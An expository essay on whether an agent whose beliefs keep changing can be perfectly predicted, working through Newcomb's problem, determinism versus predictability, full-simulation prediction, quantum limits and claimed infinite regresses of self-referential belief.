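# Whether an agent whose beliefs keep changing can be perfectly predicted

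## Newcomb's predictor and what perfect prediction means

Predicting an agent perfectly means stating what it will choose before it chooses, and always being right, but not by luck. Philosophers, computer scientists and economists disagree about whether anyone could do this. One difficulty is that the agent may hear news, think again and form opinions about the predictor between the prediction and the choice, and a perfect prediction has to account for all of it. The best-known predictor of this kind appears in Newcomb's problem, a thought experiment from decision theory (the study of how an agent should choose, given what it believes and wants).

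### Newcomb's problem

An agent faces two boxes, a clear one that holds $1,000 and an opaque one that holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent may take the opaque box alone or take both. A predictor has already forecast the choice. It put the million in the opaque box if it expected the agent to take only that box. It left the box empty if it expected the agent to take both or to leave the decision to a coin or some other random event. The agent knows these rules, the predictor knows that the agent knows them, and so on.

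| | Predictor expected one box | Predictor expected both boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Agent takes only the opaque box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Agent takes both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

William Newcomb, a physicist at the Livermore laboratory in California, devised the problem in 1960, according to *What does Newcomb's paradox teach us?* (Wolpert and Benford, 2010). Benford, who had worked with him, reports that Newcomb would take only the opaque box because he saw no point in fighting a God-like being. Robert Nozick's 1969 paper "Newcomb's Problem and Two Principles of Choice" brought the problem to philosophers, according to *What Nozick Did for Decision Theory* (Schmidtz and Wright, 2008).

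One-boxers reason that people who take one box nearly always leave with $1 million, and people who take both nearly always leave with $1,000. Two-boxers reason that the money is already in place, so taking both boxes yields $1,000 more whatever the opaque box holds. In a 2020 poll of philosophers, reported in PhilPapers' *Survey Results*, 39% of the 1,071 who answered this question favoured two boxes, 31% favoured one, and about as many gave some other answer. *2020 PhilPapers Survey Results*, a breakdown of the same poll, shows a stronger preference for two boxes among the 48 decision theorists, with 73% favouring two and 21% favouring one.

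Some people object that the predictor is impossible instead of choosing which boxes to take. For *Reflections on Newcomb's problem* (1974), Gardner gave his *Scientific American* column to Nozick, who sorted the first 148 letters from readers who had tried to resolve the paradox. Thirteen called the conditions impossible or inconsistent, and four more said the predictor cannot exist because assuming it exists leads to a contradiction.

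Nozick asked only for "enormous confidence" in the predictor's powers and wrote that it is "almost certainly" right. In setting up the problem, Wolpert and Benford make the stronger assumption that determinism supplies a perfectly accurate prediction algorithm, although they note that Newcomb never insisted on perfection. Perfect prediction means being right in every case the predictor could face, including cases that never come up, so no track record can establish it. Leslie (1991) imagines a "Professor Laplace" who has correctly predicted a player's choice twenty thousand times, even though the player often decided at the last moment and as randomly as he could. A predictor that errs on average once in twenty thousand trials would still have a better than one-in-three chance of producing that record.

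### The agent as a process

Nozick suggested picturing the predictor as a graduate student from another planet who measures the state of people's brains and then forecasts their choices. The agent keeps thinking after the measurement, and several of Gardner's readers planned to exploit this. They would sincerely settle on one box while the predictor was watching, then hope to change their minds at the last minute. Nozick replied that they underestimated the predictor. That is a fair reply, but it raises the question of what the predictor would have to compute to foresee a last-minute change of mind.

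It helps to treat the agent as a process with four parts. The agent has a *belief state*, meaning everything it believes at a given moment, with its degrees of confidence. It receives inputs, such as a remark from a bystander or a flash of light. It has an update rule, which turns the current belief state and the latest input into the next belief state. And it has a decision rule, which turns the final belief state into a choice. (The agent's wants sit inside the decision rule.) In symbols, with $b_t$ for the belief state at step $t$, $x_t$ for the input, $U$ for the update rule, $D$ for the decision rule and $T$ for the last step before the choice:

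$$b_{t+1} = U(b_t, x_{t+1}), \qquad \text{choice} = D(b_T).$$

Silent thought fits the scheme too. It is a run of steps in which the input is empty and the belief state changes anyway.

Suppose the agent starts out convinced that the predictor is a fraud and leans towards taking both boxes. Then someone shows it the predictor's record, and it leans towards taking one. A minute later it thinks of the two-boxers' argument, is convinced, and takes both. A predictor that only read the agent's first inclination from the brain scan would have correctly predicted "both", but by accident, because it missed the changes of mind in between. If the agent hadn't thought of the two-boxers' argument, the same method would have failed. So the predictor has to predict $D(b_T)$, the choice that follows from the agent's *last* belief state, and it has to be right because of how the agent works rather than by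 accident.

The last belief state will normally include the beliefs that the predictor exists and is accurate, and perhaps a guess at what it has already forecast. In the notation, these are entries in $b_t$ like any others. The two sides dispute whether they cause problems that beliefs about, say, the weather do not.

### Determinism and predictability

Wolpert and Benford's starting assumption conflates determinism with predictability, which philosophers of science distinguish. Determinism is a claim about the world, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Determinism* defines roughly as the view that, given the way things are at one time, the laws of nature fix what happens afterwards. Predictability concerns what someone can work out, so an agent's choice is predictable if somebody can arrive at it before the agent makes it.

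Determinism and perfect prediction have been linked since 1814, when the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace illustrated determinism with an imaginary intelligence, later nicknamed Laplace's demon. It knows every force in nature and the position of every particle at one instant, and it can analyse all this information, so it knows the future as certainly as the past. In a deterministic world, however, the laws of nature would fix the future even if no such intelligence existed.

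Deterministic laws don't guarantee that a perfect predictor is possible. In his reply to Gardner's readers, Nozick pointed out that the laws might not be recursive, meaning that no computer program could calculate their consequences, even though the future would be fixed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy goes further, holding that determinism and predictability have no logical connection for finite predictors inside the world. Chaotic systems can be deterministic and still be impossible for any finite forecaster to predict, because they magnify the tiniest error in the starting data. Parts of an indeterministic world, meanwhile, might be very easy to predict.

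A perfect predictor must also know the state of everything that could influence the agent before the predicted act. In the encyclopedia's example, a woman named Mary steps outside, notices a bright blue star and decides to stay out a little longer. The star's light had entered the solar system only a day or so before, so a complete description of the solar system a month earlier would not have settled what she did. That would require the state of everything within a light-month. One of Gardner's correspondents, the physicist George Fredericks, used this point against Newcomb's predictor. He argued that it could not know every light signal about to reach the agent's eyes unless it gathered information faster than light.

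### What "in principle" grants the predictor

People who say that an agent is predictable *in principle* mean to set such obstacles aside. In *Determinism and the Paradox of Predictability*, Rummens and Cuypers (2009) give their predictor unusually generous powers. It has infinitely precise information about the initial state of the universe, can store any amount of it, and can calculate to any accuracy in a finite time. They accept that no physical system could have these powers, but assuming them ensures that any remaining failure of prediction cannot come from ignorance or slowness.

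Ismael (2019), in *Determinism, Counterpredictive Devices, and the Impossibility of Laplacean Intelligences*, argues that no list of past events, however long, fixes the future by itself. Something not on the list could always disturb the outcome, so the predictor also needs to know that the list is complete, and nothing inside the world can know that. On her view, this limit follows from what determinism means, so it can't be dismissed as a mere shortage of information. She may well be right. But to find out whether *changing beliefs* defeat a predictor, we have to assume that it has the data it needs. Otherwise it fails because of some unlisted influence, such as starlight, and the question about beliefs never comes up.

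So the predictor gets the agent's initial belief state, its update and decision rules, all the inputs it will receive from the rest of the world, the laws, and as much computing power as the predictor can use. Given Nozick's worry, the laws must also be ones a program can follow, since more computing power doesn't help with a calculation that no program can perform. Rummens and Cuypers require the prediction at a definite time, with a finite interval left before the choice. Otherwise a "predictor" could wait until the agent's hand was on the box and the agent had no time left to react.

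This leaves open whether the predictor may influence the agent. Laplace's intelligence is naturally read as an *external predictor*, which stands outside the world it predicts and has no effect on it. An *embedded predictor* is part of that world and can influence it. Rummens and Cuypers hold that determinism guarantees that external prediction is possible, but not that embedded prediction is, even with the unlimited powers just described. If Newcomb's predictor is a visiting student with a brain scanner, it is plainly embedded, but it need not influence the agent.

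### "Every agent" and "some predictor"

Two claims sound alike and differ a great deal:

- For every agent, there is a predictor that gets it right.
- There is one predictor that gets every agent right.

Legg (2006), in *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?*, proves that for every endless sequence of 0s and 1s that a program can generate, some program can predict it, but no single program can predict them all. Such a sequence could represent an agent's daily yes-or-no choices. The predictor sees the choices so far and names the next one.

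The first claim is true here. Some program generates the sequence, so a predictor can count the choices so far, run that program one step further, and report the result. This predictor is always right. The second claim is false. For any predictor that a computer can run, another program can generate a sequence by running the predictor at each step and writing down the symbol it did not predict. That sequence is of the permitted kind, and the predictor gets every entry wrong. Suppose the predictor first guesses 0 and then always guesses that the last symbol will repeat. The construction yields 1, 0, 1, 0 and so on, so this predictor is wrong every time, even though the sequence is easy to predict.

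*Solomonoff induction* (2026) calls a predictor universally reliable if it *eventually* converges on the correct predictions for all computable patterns, even if it makes mistakes early on. Legg's construction shows that no computable predictor meets this weaker standard, because each one keeps making mistakes forever on some computable pattern.

The first claim can be trivially true. If an agent faces Newcomb's boxes only once, then either a predictor that always answers "one box" or one that always answers "both boxes" will be right about that agent. This is why perfect prediction has to exclude luck. A predictor that is perfect for a given agent gives the right answer for any inputs the agent might have received. A predictor that always gives the same answer can do this only for an agent that would have made the same choice whatever the inputs.

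Claims that prediction is impossible come in the same two strengths. The claim that every predictor fails on some agent rules out a single predictor that works on all agents, but each agent could still have a predictor that works on it. The claim that some agent defeats every predictor is much stronger, because it rules out any working predictor for that agent. Rummens and Cuypers observe that arguments from a predictor's finite powers typically yield the weaker kind of result, because such arguments start with a given predictor and then construct an event it cannot predict. They themselves aim to establish the stronger kind, a single event that no embedded predictor could foretell, and for that they need the predictor to reveal its answer.

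### Hidden and revealed predictions

A waiter is sure that Ruth, a regular customer, will order the fish, and he writes "fish" on a slip. If he keeps the slip in his apron and his manner doesn't give it away, he has made a *hidden prediction*, which doesn't influence what Ruth believes or does before she orders. If he tells her, it is a *revealed prediction*, and it becomes one of the things she considers when deciding what to order.

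Ruth's *response function* is the rule that gives her order for each prediction she might hear. Suppose she orders the fish whether the waiter says "fish" or "soup". Then "fish" is a *fixed point*, a prediction that comes true when she learns it, and "soup" is not. If $f$ is the response function, a fixed point is any prediction $p$ for which $f(p) = p$. A customer who always orders the dish the waiter names has two fixed points, and one who always orders the other dish has none.

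Newcomb's prediction is hidden in the sense that the opaque box stays shut until the agent has chosen and the predictor gives no hints. The agent knows that a prediction has been made and may have firm views about what was predicted, but it has formed those views from the rules, the predictor's record and its knowledge of itself.

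## Whether the prediction must be rerun each time the agent's beliefs change

In Newcomb's problem the agent goes on thinking after the predictor has closed the opaque box. Its beliefs may change several times before it chooses, so it can seem that the predictor has to *rerun* the prediction after each change, meaning that it has to compute the prediction again from the start. Write $b_s$ for the belief state at the moment $s$ when the predictor does its work, and $b_T$ for the last belief state before the choice. The argument then goes like this:

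1. The agent's choice depends on $b_T$.
2. The predictor computes its prediction from an earlier belief state, $b_s$.
3. A prediction computed from $b_s$ can state only what the agent would choose if it kept the beliefs it has at $s$.
4. So every change of belief after $s$ puts the prediction out of date, and the predictor has to rerun it.

An agent can keep changing its mind until it touches the box. If the argument works, no prediction made before then is final. Assuming determinism wouldn't avoid this conclusion, because none of the argument's steps involves chance.

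Steps 1 and 2 are true for the predictors at issue here, but step 3 is false. Starting from $b_s$, a predictor can do two quite different calculations:

$$\text{snapshot} = D(b_s), \qquad \text{full run} = D\big(U(\dots U(U(b_s, x_{s+1}), x_{s+2}) \dots, x_T)\big).$$

The snapshot applies the agent's decision rule $D$ directly to its current beliefs, as if the agent were about to choose. The full run first applies the update rule $U$ to each input in turn, producing every belief state the agent will have, and then applies $D$ to the last one. Step 3 is true of snapshots but not of a full run, because a full run starts from $b_s$ and ends with the choice that follows from $b_T$. The full run therefore doesn't have to be repeated when the agent's beliefs change, just as an astronomer who works out the date of an eclipse from the moon's position tonight doesn't have to start again tomorrow when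 the moon has moved.

Hoang (2020), in *Purely Bayesian counterfactuals versus Newcomb's paradox*, assumes that a predictor that knows the agent's decision process and all its inputs can simply simulate the process. But he also describes a problem close to the one behind the rerun argument. He divides an agent into a part that forms beliefs and a part that decides, and supposes that the first part inspects the second and knows exactly what data it has. The first part still can't be certain of the outcome, because the second may change slightly in the seconds before it decides. This is a good reason to distrust a prediction based on a snapshot of the agent, but a full simulation has trouble only if the change comes from something the model leaves out.

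The full run needs all the inputs up to $T$ before it starts, so it matters that the prediction is hidden. The agent may hear the lid close and spend an hour guessing what the predictor did. But the lid sounds the same whatever the prediction was, so the predictor can include the sound in the model before it knows the answer. If the predictor were going to announce the prediction, one of the inputs would be the result of the calculation that needs it. Whether the predictor could rerun a revealed prediction until the result stops changing is a different problem. The model also includes the agent's guesses about a hidden prediction, although whether those guesses start a regress of their own is still an open question.

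### An agent that changes its mind twice

Suppose an agent is unsure whether the predictor is reliable (right 90% of the time) or guessing (right 50% of the time). It takes only the opaque box if it is more than 50% confident that the predictor is reliable, and otherwise it takes both boxes. It starts at 50% and then sees three of the predictor's past forecasts, one after another. The first two were right and the third was wrong.

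The agent revises its confidence by Bayes' rule, the standard rule for learning from evidence. If its confidence in "reliable" is $p$, its new confidence is

$$\frac{0.9p}{0.9p + 0.5(1-p)} \ \text{ after a right forecast}, \qquad \frac{0.1p}{0.1p + 0.5(1-p)} \ \text{ after a wrong one}.$$

| What the agent has seen | Confidence in "reliable" | What it would choose at this point |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.5 | Both boxes |
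| Right | 0.643 | One box |
| Right, right | 0.764 | One box |
| Right, right, wrong | 0.393 | Both boxes |

The agent takes both boxes. A predictor that used a snapshot of the agent after the second item would have wrongly predicted one box. A snapshot from the very start would have correctly predicted both boxes, but only by luck, since the prediction would have been the same if all three forecasts had been right and the agent had ended up taking one box. A single full run from the start, with the three items as inputs, goes through 0.643, 0.764 and 0.393 and correctly predicts both boxes, even though the agent changes its mind twice along the way.

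This agent's decision rule is rather odd. In *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, the statistician Neal (2026) calculates that someone who compares the average winnings of one-boxers and two-boxers should take one box whenever the predictor's accuracy is above 0.5005. The agent in the example ends up putting that accuracy at about 0.66, yet it takes both boxes. The predictor has to model the rule the agent actually follows, whether or not it is a good one. Neal thinks much of the predictor's skill would lie in working out which decision method each person uses.

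Some people have tried to predict the agent from a snapshot by leaving it no time to change its mind. Neal mentions Peter Slezak's proposal to use brain recordings that show a decision about 350 to 400 milliseconds before the person is aware of making it. Neal finds this ridiculous, because the problem is only interesting if the agent has ample time to think after the predictor has filled the boxes. Wolfgang Spohn suggests that thinking about the boxes merely reveals a view the agent already held, so the real decision came before the prediction. Neal replies that people can reconsider a view and reach a quite different conclusion, which seems right. The agent in the example has no hidden decision at the start, because its choice depends on records it hasn't seen yet.

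### Inputs the predictor could not foresee

Suppose the predictor knows in advance what the first two items will be but not the third. It assumes the third will be another right forecast, computes a final confidence of 0.854, and predicts that the agent will take one box. But the third item is a wrong forecast, and the agent takes both boxes after seeing it. To predict this correctly, the predictor would have had to recompute the last step from 0.764, the agent's confidence after the first two items.

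So a prediction sometimes needs a rerun because it left out an input, not because the agent's beliefs changed. The agent's earlier switch from taking both boxes to taking one was in the model and required no rerun. The predictor needs at most one rerun for each input it failed to foresee, so the reruns eventually end. Newcomb's predictor can't use even one, however, because the box is already shut when the unforeseen input arrives.

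An alternative is to predict a table instead of a single choice:

| Third item | Final confidence in "reliable" | Choice |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 0.854 | One box |
| Wrong | 0.393 | Both boxes |

The predictor can write this down before the agent sees the third item and will never have to revise it. Aaronson (2013), in *The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine*, bases his definition of a predictable system on the same idea. A predictor studies a system for a while and then, at a set time, must produce a function that takes any future inputs and gives probabilities for what the system will do. His definition tests this function only on the inputs that actually arrive, but he mentions that one could also demand accuracy for all possible inputs, as perfect prediction requires.

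Such tables can get very large. If the agent will receive $n$ inputs and each could go either of two ways, there are $2^n$ rows, which is more than a billion for thirty inputs. But nobody has to write them all out. Aaronson accepts a program that works out any row on request, even if it is slow. Many rows may also collapse into one. The agent in the example ends up with the same confidence whatever order the items come in, because after $r$ right forecasts and $w$ wrong ones its odds on "reliable" are simply

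$$1.8^{\,r} \times 0.2^{\,w} \text{ to } 1.$$

Four rows cover all eight possible sequences of three items, and the agent takes one box only if all three forecasts are right.

A correct table shows completely how the agent would respond, but it may not be enough for Newcomb's predictor to decide whether to put the million in the box, because that decision requires a single answer. Sometimes the rows agree. If the first two items had been one right forecast and one wrong one, the agent would take both boxes whatever came third, with a confidence of either 0.393 or 0.067. After two right forecasts the rows disagree, so the predictor has to find out what the third item will be.

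### Modelling the surroundings and the memory

To find out, the predictor must model whatever produces the third item, such as the person who chooses which old forecasts to show. Neal accepts this requirement. He writes that a predictor that simulates someone's thoughts must also simulate their physical surroundings, perhaps down to the coins they flip. If those surroundings include other people whose beliefs change, the predictor must model them too.

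Aaronson thinks that a predictor inside the world could never measure everything around the person, so he proposes to count as inputs only what arrives at the boundary of the brain, such as signals in the optic and auditory nerves and hormone levels in the blood. Microchips could copy these inputs to the predictor, which he thought in 2013 might be possible in 50 or 100 years. The predictor would then not need to know about a distant star whose light was on its way, because it would receive the signal when the light reached the eye. This works well with a table, because the predictor can look up each row as the inputs arrive, but it doesn't help a predictor that has to fill a box before they arrive.

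The agent's memory is similarly hard to model because any part of it might affect the choice. Neal imagines someone who takes one box if the digits of their phone number add up to an even number. Aaronson imagines someone who decides based on the number of letters in the name of an obscure childhood friend. To predict such people correctly, a predictor needs access to almost everything they remember. Aaronson concludes that a reliable predictor would have to run a simulation detailed enough to count as a second copy of the person, which raises the question of how the person can tell that they aren't the copy.

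A predictor that is allowed some mistakes doesn't need to model anyone's beliefs. Neal describes one that sorts people into categories, such as graduate students in philosophy, and predicts whatever most people in that category have done before. Its statistics account for changes of mind to some extent, because they record what people did after they had finished thinking. This is another counterexample to step 3 of the rerun argument, since facts collected early can be evidence about a late choice. But such a predictor will be wrong about a philosophy student who doesn't reason like the others, and Neal argues that near-perfect prediction requires simulating people's thoughts.

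Present-day predictions of individual choices are only modestly accurate. Aaronson reports an experiment in which Soon and colleagues used brain scans to predict which of two buttons a person would press. Their predictions, made four or more seconds ahead, were right about 60% of the time. A program Aaronson had once written asked people to press two keys in any order they liked and guessed each next key from patterns in the earlier ones. It regularly got about 70% right without a brain scan. Both tasks involved quick choices between buttons, with little of the deliberation that makes Newcomb's agent hard to predict.

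### Whether there is a shortcut

For the agent in the example, the predictor can reach the answer without a full run through the belief states. It only has to count the right and wrong forecasts and use the formula for the odds.

Other processes seem to have no such shortcut. Stephen Wolfram, who popularized the idea in his 2002 book *A New Kind of Science*, calls a process *computationally irreducible* if nobody can work out exactly what it will do without at least as much computation as the process itself performs. If an agent's deliberation is irreducible, a predictor can learn the exact result only by going through every step of the deliberation.

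An agent can be predicted even if its thinking is computationally irreducible. Irreducibility sets a minimum amount of work, but a predictor with a faster machine can do all of that work and still finish first. Irreducibility also concerns exact results for a whole process, whereas Newcomb's predictor only needs to know whether the agent will take one box or two. Navot Israeli and Nigel Goldenfeld found in 2004 that approximate descriptions can predict some complex systems, and many different trains of thought lead to the same choice. So there may be a shortcut to predicting the agent's choice even if there is none to predicting every detail of its thinking.

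Aaronson argues more generally that limits on computation can't stop one person from predicting another. He considers an objection based on the time hierarchy theorem, a result about how much more a computer can do with more time. The theorem implies that predicting an agent may take as much computing power as the agent uses. He accepts this but points out that Alice needs only slightly more computing power than Bob to predict him. For example, a single program can simulate every program that takes $n^2$ steps on an input of length $n$, using only about $n^{2.0001}$ steps.

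This is consistent with Legg's proof that every computable predictor fails on some computable sequence. Legg's sequence comes from a program that runs the predictor and then outputs something other than what it predicted, so the program has to do at least as much computing as the predictor. Alice only has to predict agents with less computing power than she has, so Bob can't run her predictor.

Aaronson agrees that Alice must not tell Bob her prediction before it comes true, because he could then defy it. She can still prove afterwards that she had it. She might seal it in an envelope that Bob opens after he has acted, or give him an encrypted version that she can't alter later and withhold the key until he has chosen. Both methods keep the prediction hidden, so Bob's changes of mind are just more steps for her to compute. The argument assumes that Alice knows Bob's state and his inputs,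 and Aaronson thinks any real obstacle would lie in that assumption.

### Physical limits on learning the agent's state

In classical physics, no known principle prevents Alice from measuring Bob's brain as precisely as she likes without disturbing it. Chaos makes her task harder, but she can always try to measure more precisely. Aaronson argues that quantum mechanics might prevent such a measurement.

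Randomness is one reason an agent might not be perfectly predictable. Quantum mechanics gives only probabilities for the outcomes of some events, and Aaronson regards it as settled that no hidden pattern fixes those outcomes in advance. If an agent's choice depended on such an event, even complete knowledge of the agent would not allow perfect prediction. In Neal's example, half of a group of people take one box with probability 0.8 and the other half with probability 0.2, using a device that nobody can predict. A predictor that knows which half each person belongs to will be right 80% of the time. These people aren't perfectly predictable, but Aaronson would still call them predictable in the sense that physicists can predict a radioactive atom, because the probabilities are known.

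The other reason is that Alice may be unable to learn Bob's state. The *no-cloning theorem* rules out any physical procedure that takes a system in an arbitrary quantum state and produces two systems in that state. The simplest example is a qubit, the smallest unit of quantum information. Its state is $\alpha|0\rangle + \beta|1\rangle$, where $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are numbers that can vary continuously. Measuring the qubit gives one of two results and destroys the rest of the information about $\alpha$ and $\beta$, so a machine can't copy the qubit by measuring it. It would have to produce two qubits in the original state some other way, and such a pair is described by the numbers $\alpha^2$, $\alpha\beta$ and $\beta^2$. But quantum systems evolve linearly, so $\alpha$ and $\beta$ can only appear in the result multiplied by fixed numbers, and no machine can copy every state. Someone who knows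 how a state was prepared can prepare it again, but nobody has that knowledge about Bob's brain.

Alice may still be able to predict Bob, because she needs only the information that bears on his choice, not a perfect copy of him. Aaronson thinks the evidence is overwhelming that the brain stores and processes information classically at the scale that most interests neuroscientists, and classical information can be read without destroying it. The no-cloning theorem matters only if much smaller events sometimes change a decision. In Aaronson's example of how this could happen, an electron in the brain absorbs a photon, which slightly shifts a few molecules near one of the channels that control whether a neuron fires. The channel opens, the neuron fires, other neurons follow, and eventually the person does something different. Chaos would then have amplified a quantum state that Alice could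 not have copied.

Aaronson asks whether such a chain takes seconds, hours or days, and nobody knows. If it usually takes days, Alice might safely predict what Bob will do in the next ten minutes, which is all Newcomb's problem requires. If it takes seconds, she might fail even with a perfect classical scanner. Aaronson says both possibilities are consistent with known physics, and he is sceptical of his own more speculative proposal about how quantum states could make people unpredictable.

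Without a scanner, Alice could try to learn how Bob works by watching him. Aaronson considers a predictor that starts with every possible program as a hypothesis and gives more weight to the shorter ones. It may make about as many serious mistakes as there are bits in the program that describes Bob. If that program takes $10^{14}$ bits, roughly one for each connection between neurons, that is about 40,000 bits for every second of an 80-year life, so the predictor could keep making serious mistakes until Bob died.

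None of these limits applies to an ordinary computer program. A predictor can read a computer's memory and disks, monitor its input ports, and run the same program as far into the future as needed. Aaronson gives this as a standard example of a predictable system. If the computer contains a quantum source of random numbers, the predictor can still calculate the probabilities very accurately.

Neal (2006), in *Puzzles of Anthropic Reasoning Resolved Using Full Non-indexical Conditioning*, raised a doubt like Aaronson's several years earlier. He argued that the only plausible way to predict people so accurately is to measure their brains and simulate what happens next. This is far beyond present technology, and it may be impossible in principle if quantum effects are crucial to how the brain works. In his 2026 paper, Neal still thinks simulating thoughts may be beyond any possible technology.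 He leaves the perfect predictor out of his analysis because he doesn't see how one could exist in the real world. He adds that even if one did, it's hard to see how the person choosing could be certain of it.

A predictor with a tiny error rate would be enough for Newcomb's problem, but the source of the errors matters. In a note to the 2006 paper, Neal imagines a highly accurate simulation followed by a careless assistant who sometimes fills the box wrongly. The assistant's mistakes have nothing to do with who is choosing, so nobody has reason to think that they in particular can beat the predictor. But if the simulation went wrong whenever a person thought of one particular argument, anyone who thought of it would have good reason to doubt the prediction, however accurate the predictor was overall.

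## Whether believing that one is predicted starts an infinite regress

An agent in Newcomb's problem can try to guess what the predictor has forecast. But the forecast depends on how the agent thinks, so the agent may then wonder what the predictor expected it to guess, and then how the predictor expected it to respond to that question. A predictor that simulates the agent in one complete run has to simulate this reasoning too. If the reasoning has infinitely many levels, it seems the run can never finish.

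### Holmes and Moriarty

The economist Oskar Morgenstern raised a similar problem in a 1928 book on economic forecasting. According to Friedman's *Fortune Tellers* (2014), Morgenstern thought the economy was too complex to show the regular patterns that forecasters looked for. He also thought business forecasting was impossible in principle, because people react to any widely accepted forecast, and their reactions make it fail. He compared forecasters to Sherlock Holmes and Professor Moriarty, who try to outguess each other without revealing their plans.

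In Arthur Conan Doyle's story, Holmes leaves London on a train to Dover that stops at Canterbury, with Moriarty in pursuit. Holmes escapes if they get off at different stations. If Moriarty expects Holmes to go to Dover, he will go there too, so Holmes should get off at Canterbury. But Moriarty can foresee this and go to Canterbury, so Holmes should stay on to Dover, and so on. Morgenstern called this an insoluble paradox, an "endless chain of reciprocally conjectural reactions and counter-reactions", and thought that adding more people made it worse. He used the example again in a 1935 article, where he argued that perfect foresight is impossible and that theories of economic equilibrium could not assume it.

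Part of Morgenstern's conclusion follows without an infinite regress. Let $h$ be the station where Holmes gets off and $m$ the station where Moriarty does. If Moriarty foresees Holmes's choice perfectly and acts on it, then $m = h$. If Holmes foresees Moriarty's choice perfectly and acts on it, then $h \neq m$. These can't both be true, so only one of the two men can have perfect foresight. In the story, Holmes correctly foresees that Moriarty will rush to Dover, and he gets off at Canterbury. In Newcomb's problem, at most the predictor has perfect foresight, so Morgenstern's argument doesn't rule it out. That conclusion doesn't extend to cases where the agent could work out the prediction for itself.

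In 1937 Friedrich Hayek, apparently in reply to Morgenstern, argued that equilibrium requires people to be right only about the points that bear on their own plans. Morgenstern found a way to end the chain in *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior* (1944), which he wrote with John von Neumann. They scored the outcomes for Moriarty as 100 if he catches Holmes, −50 if Holmes reaches Dover and escapes, and 0 if Holmes gets off at Canterbury while Moriarty goes on to Dover. In their solution, both men choose at random, with Holmes getting off at Canterbury 60% of the time and Moriarty going to Dover 60% of the time. Even if Moriarty knows Holmes's probabilities, he can expect a score of 40 at either station, so he has no reason to change his plan. This ends the chain, but neither man can predict where the other will get off. Newcomb's agent would gain little by choosing at random, since the predictor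 leaves the opaque box empty if it expects a random choice.

### Maitzen and Wilson's regress

Maitzen and Wilson (2003), in *Newcomb's Hidden Regress*, find a regress in the statement of Newcomb's problem, before the agent has guessed anything. They ask what circumstances the agent is in, and consider these descriptions:

- C1: The agent faces the two boxes but has no belief about whether the opaque box's contents depend on a prediction.
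- C2: The agent faces the two boxes and believes that the predictor has made a prediction of how many boxes it will take.
- C3: The agent faces the two boxes and believes that the predictor has made a prediction of two boxes.

Neither C1 nor C3 is Newcomb's problem, because in each case the agent should obviously take both boxes. In C1, it has no reason to leave $1,000 behind. In C3, it believes the predictor expected it to take both boxes, so it will infer that the opaque box is empty.

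C2 looks right, but Maitzen and Wilson ask which circumstances "how many boxes it will take" refers to. They can't be the circumstances of C1. Maitzen and Wilson say we can't answer "these circumstances" either, since those are what we are trying to describe. So the phrase must be short for "how many boxes it will take when it believes that the predictor has made a prediction of how many boxes it will take". The longer phrase ends with the same words, which have to be expanded again, and so on forever. They argue that the only way to stop is to let the words simply mean "two boxes", which turns C2 into C3 and makes the problem trivial.

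They conclude that nobody can describe the circumstances in finitely many words. Since nobody can understand an infinitely long description, nobody can understand Newcomb's problem, let alone solve it. The predictor's accuracy and method make no difference.

They find a similar regress in the prisoner's dilemma, a two-player game in which each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if they both cooperate than if they both defect. They say that when two players play the game only once, a rational player will cooperate only if she believes that the other will. Her payoff then depends on whether the other believes that she believes that the other believes, and so on. They exempt the repeated game because a player doesn't need to believe that the other will cooperate to follow a strategy such as Tit-for-Tat, which starts by cooperating and then copies the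 other player's last move. But a table of four pairs of payoffs fully defines the one-shot game, and a player can understand the table without knowing what anybody believes, so an argument that implies the game is incomprehensible probably contains a mistake.

One of the three objections Maitzen and Wilson answer is that game theory is full of harmless circles. For example, a player is rational if she chooses the best strategy given that the other player is rational, and vice versa. Maitzen and Wilson reply that this is useless as a definition of "rational", since only someone who already knew what the word meant could follow it. That's true, but game theorists don't need to define it that way. A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies in which each player's strategy is the best reply to the others', and anyone can check whether a given set meets this condition.

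Another objection is that people understand the idea of a God who foreknows their actions, even though believing in such a God leads to the same regress. Maitzen and Wilson reply that they don't claim to understand that idea, and that philosophers have challenged its coherence.

The remaining objection does without a predictor altogether. The agent only has to accept that the opaque box probably holds the million if it takes one box and is probably empty if it takes both. Maitzen and Wilson reply that people need some reason to accept these conditional probabilities while also believing that their choice doesn't influence the box, and the story of the predictor is supposed to supply it. They add that the regress comes back anyway. The probability of the million given one-boxing is

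$$P(\text{million} \mid \text{one box}) = \frac{P(\text{million and one box})}{P(\text{one box})},$$

which is undefined if the agent is certain not to take one box. A rational agent, they say, gives one-boxing a probability above zero only if it accepts the conditional probabilities. But it can accept them only if it gives one-boxing a probability above zero, and so on.

These two requirements form a circle, but an agent can meet both at once. Suppose its beliefs are as follows:

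| | Million in the opaque box | Opaque box empty |
|---|---|---|
| Agent takes one box | 0.495 | 0.005 |
| Agent takes both boxes | 0.005 | 0.495 |

The agent gives one-boxing a probability of 0.5, and the probability of the million given one-boxing is 0.495/0.5, or 99%. Four numbers are enough to describe these beliefs. The agent also doesn't have to reason repeatedly from its choice to the prediction and back to arrive at them. It can start out unsure what it will do, look at how often the predictor was right about other people, and adopt the conditional probabilities from that record.

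### Finite descriptions that refer to themselves

Three different regresses are possible. A description might never end, an agent's beliefs might have infinitely many levels, or a calculation might never finish. Maitzen and Wilson's argument is about description.

Consider "the number that equals half of itself plus three". Somebody who keeps replacing "itself" with the whole phrase will never finish, because each replacement contains the word again. But the phrase has nine words and picks out exactly one number:

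$$x = \tfrac{x}{2} + 3, \qquad \text{so } x = 6.$$

Some descriptions that refer to themselves fail to pick out a single thing. "The number equal to itself plus one" fits no number, and "the number equal to itself" fits every number. We have to check what fits such a description, because the fact that it can be expanded endlessly doesn't settle the question.

A description of Newcomb's problem doesn't have to refer to itself. Gaifman (1999), in *Self Reference and the Acyclicity of Rational Choice*, points out that a sentence can refer to a particular sentence, even itself, by giving the place and time of writing, without words like "this" or "now". The same method works for choices. Suppose the agent will choose in Room 4 at noon on Tuesday. Then C2 becomes "The agent faces the two boxes and believes that the predictor has forecast the choice it will make in Room 4 at noon on Tuesday". The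 agent must also believe that it is in Room 4 and that noon on Tuesday is approaching, or it would have no reason to connect the forecast with the boxes in front of it. C2 and these added beliefs can be stated in a few dozen words.

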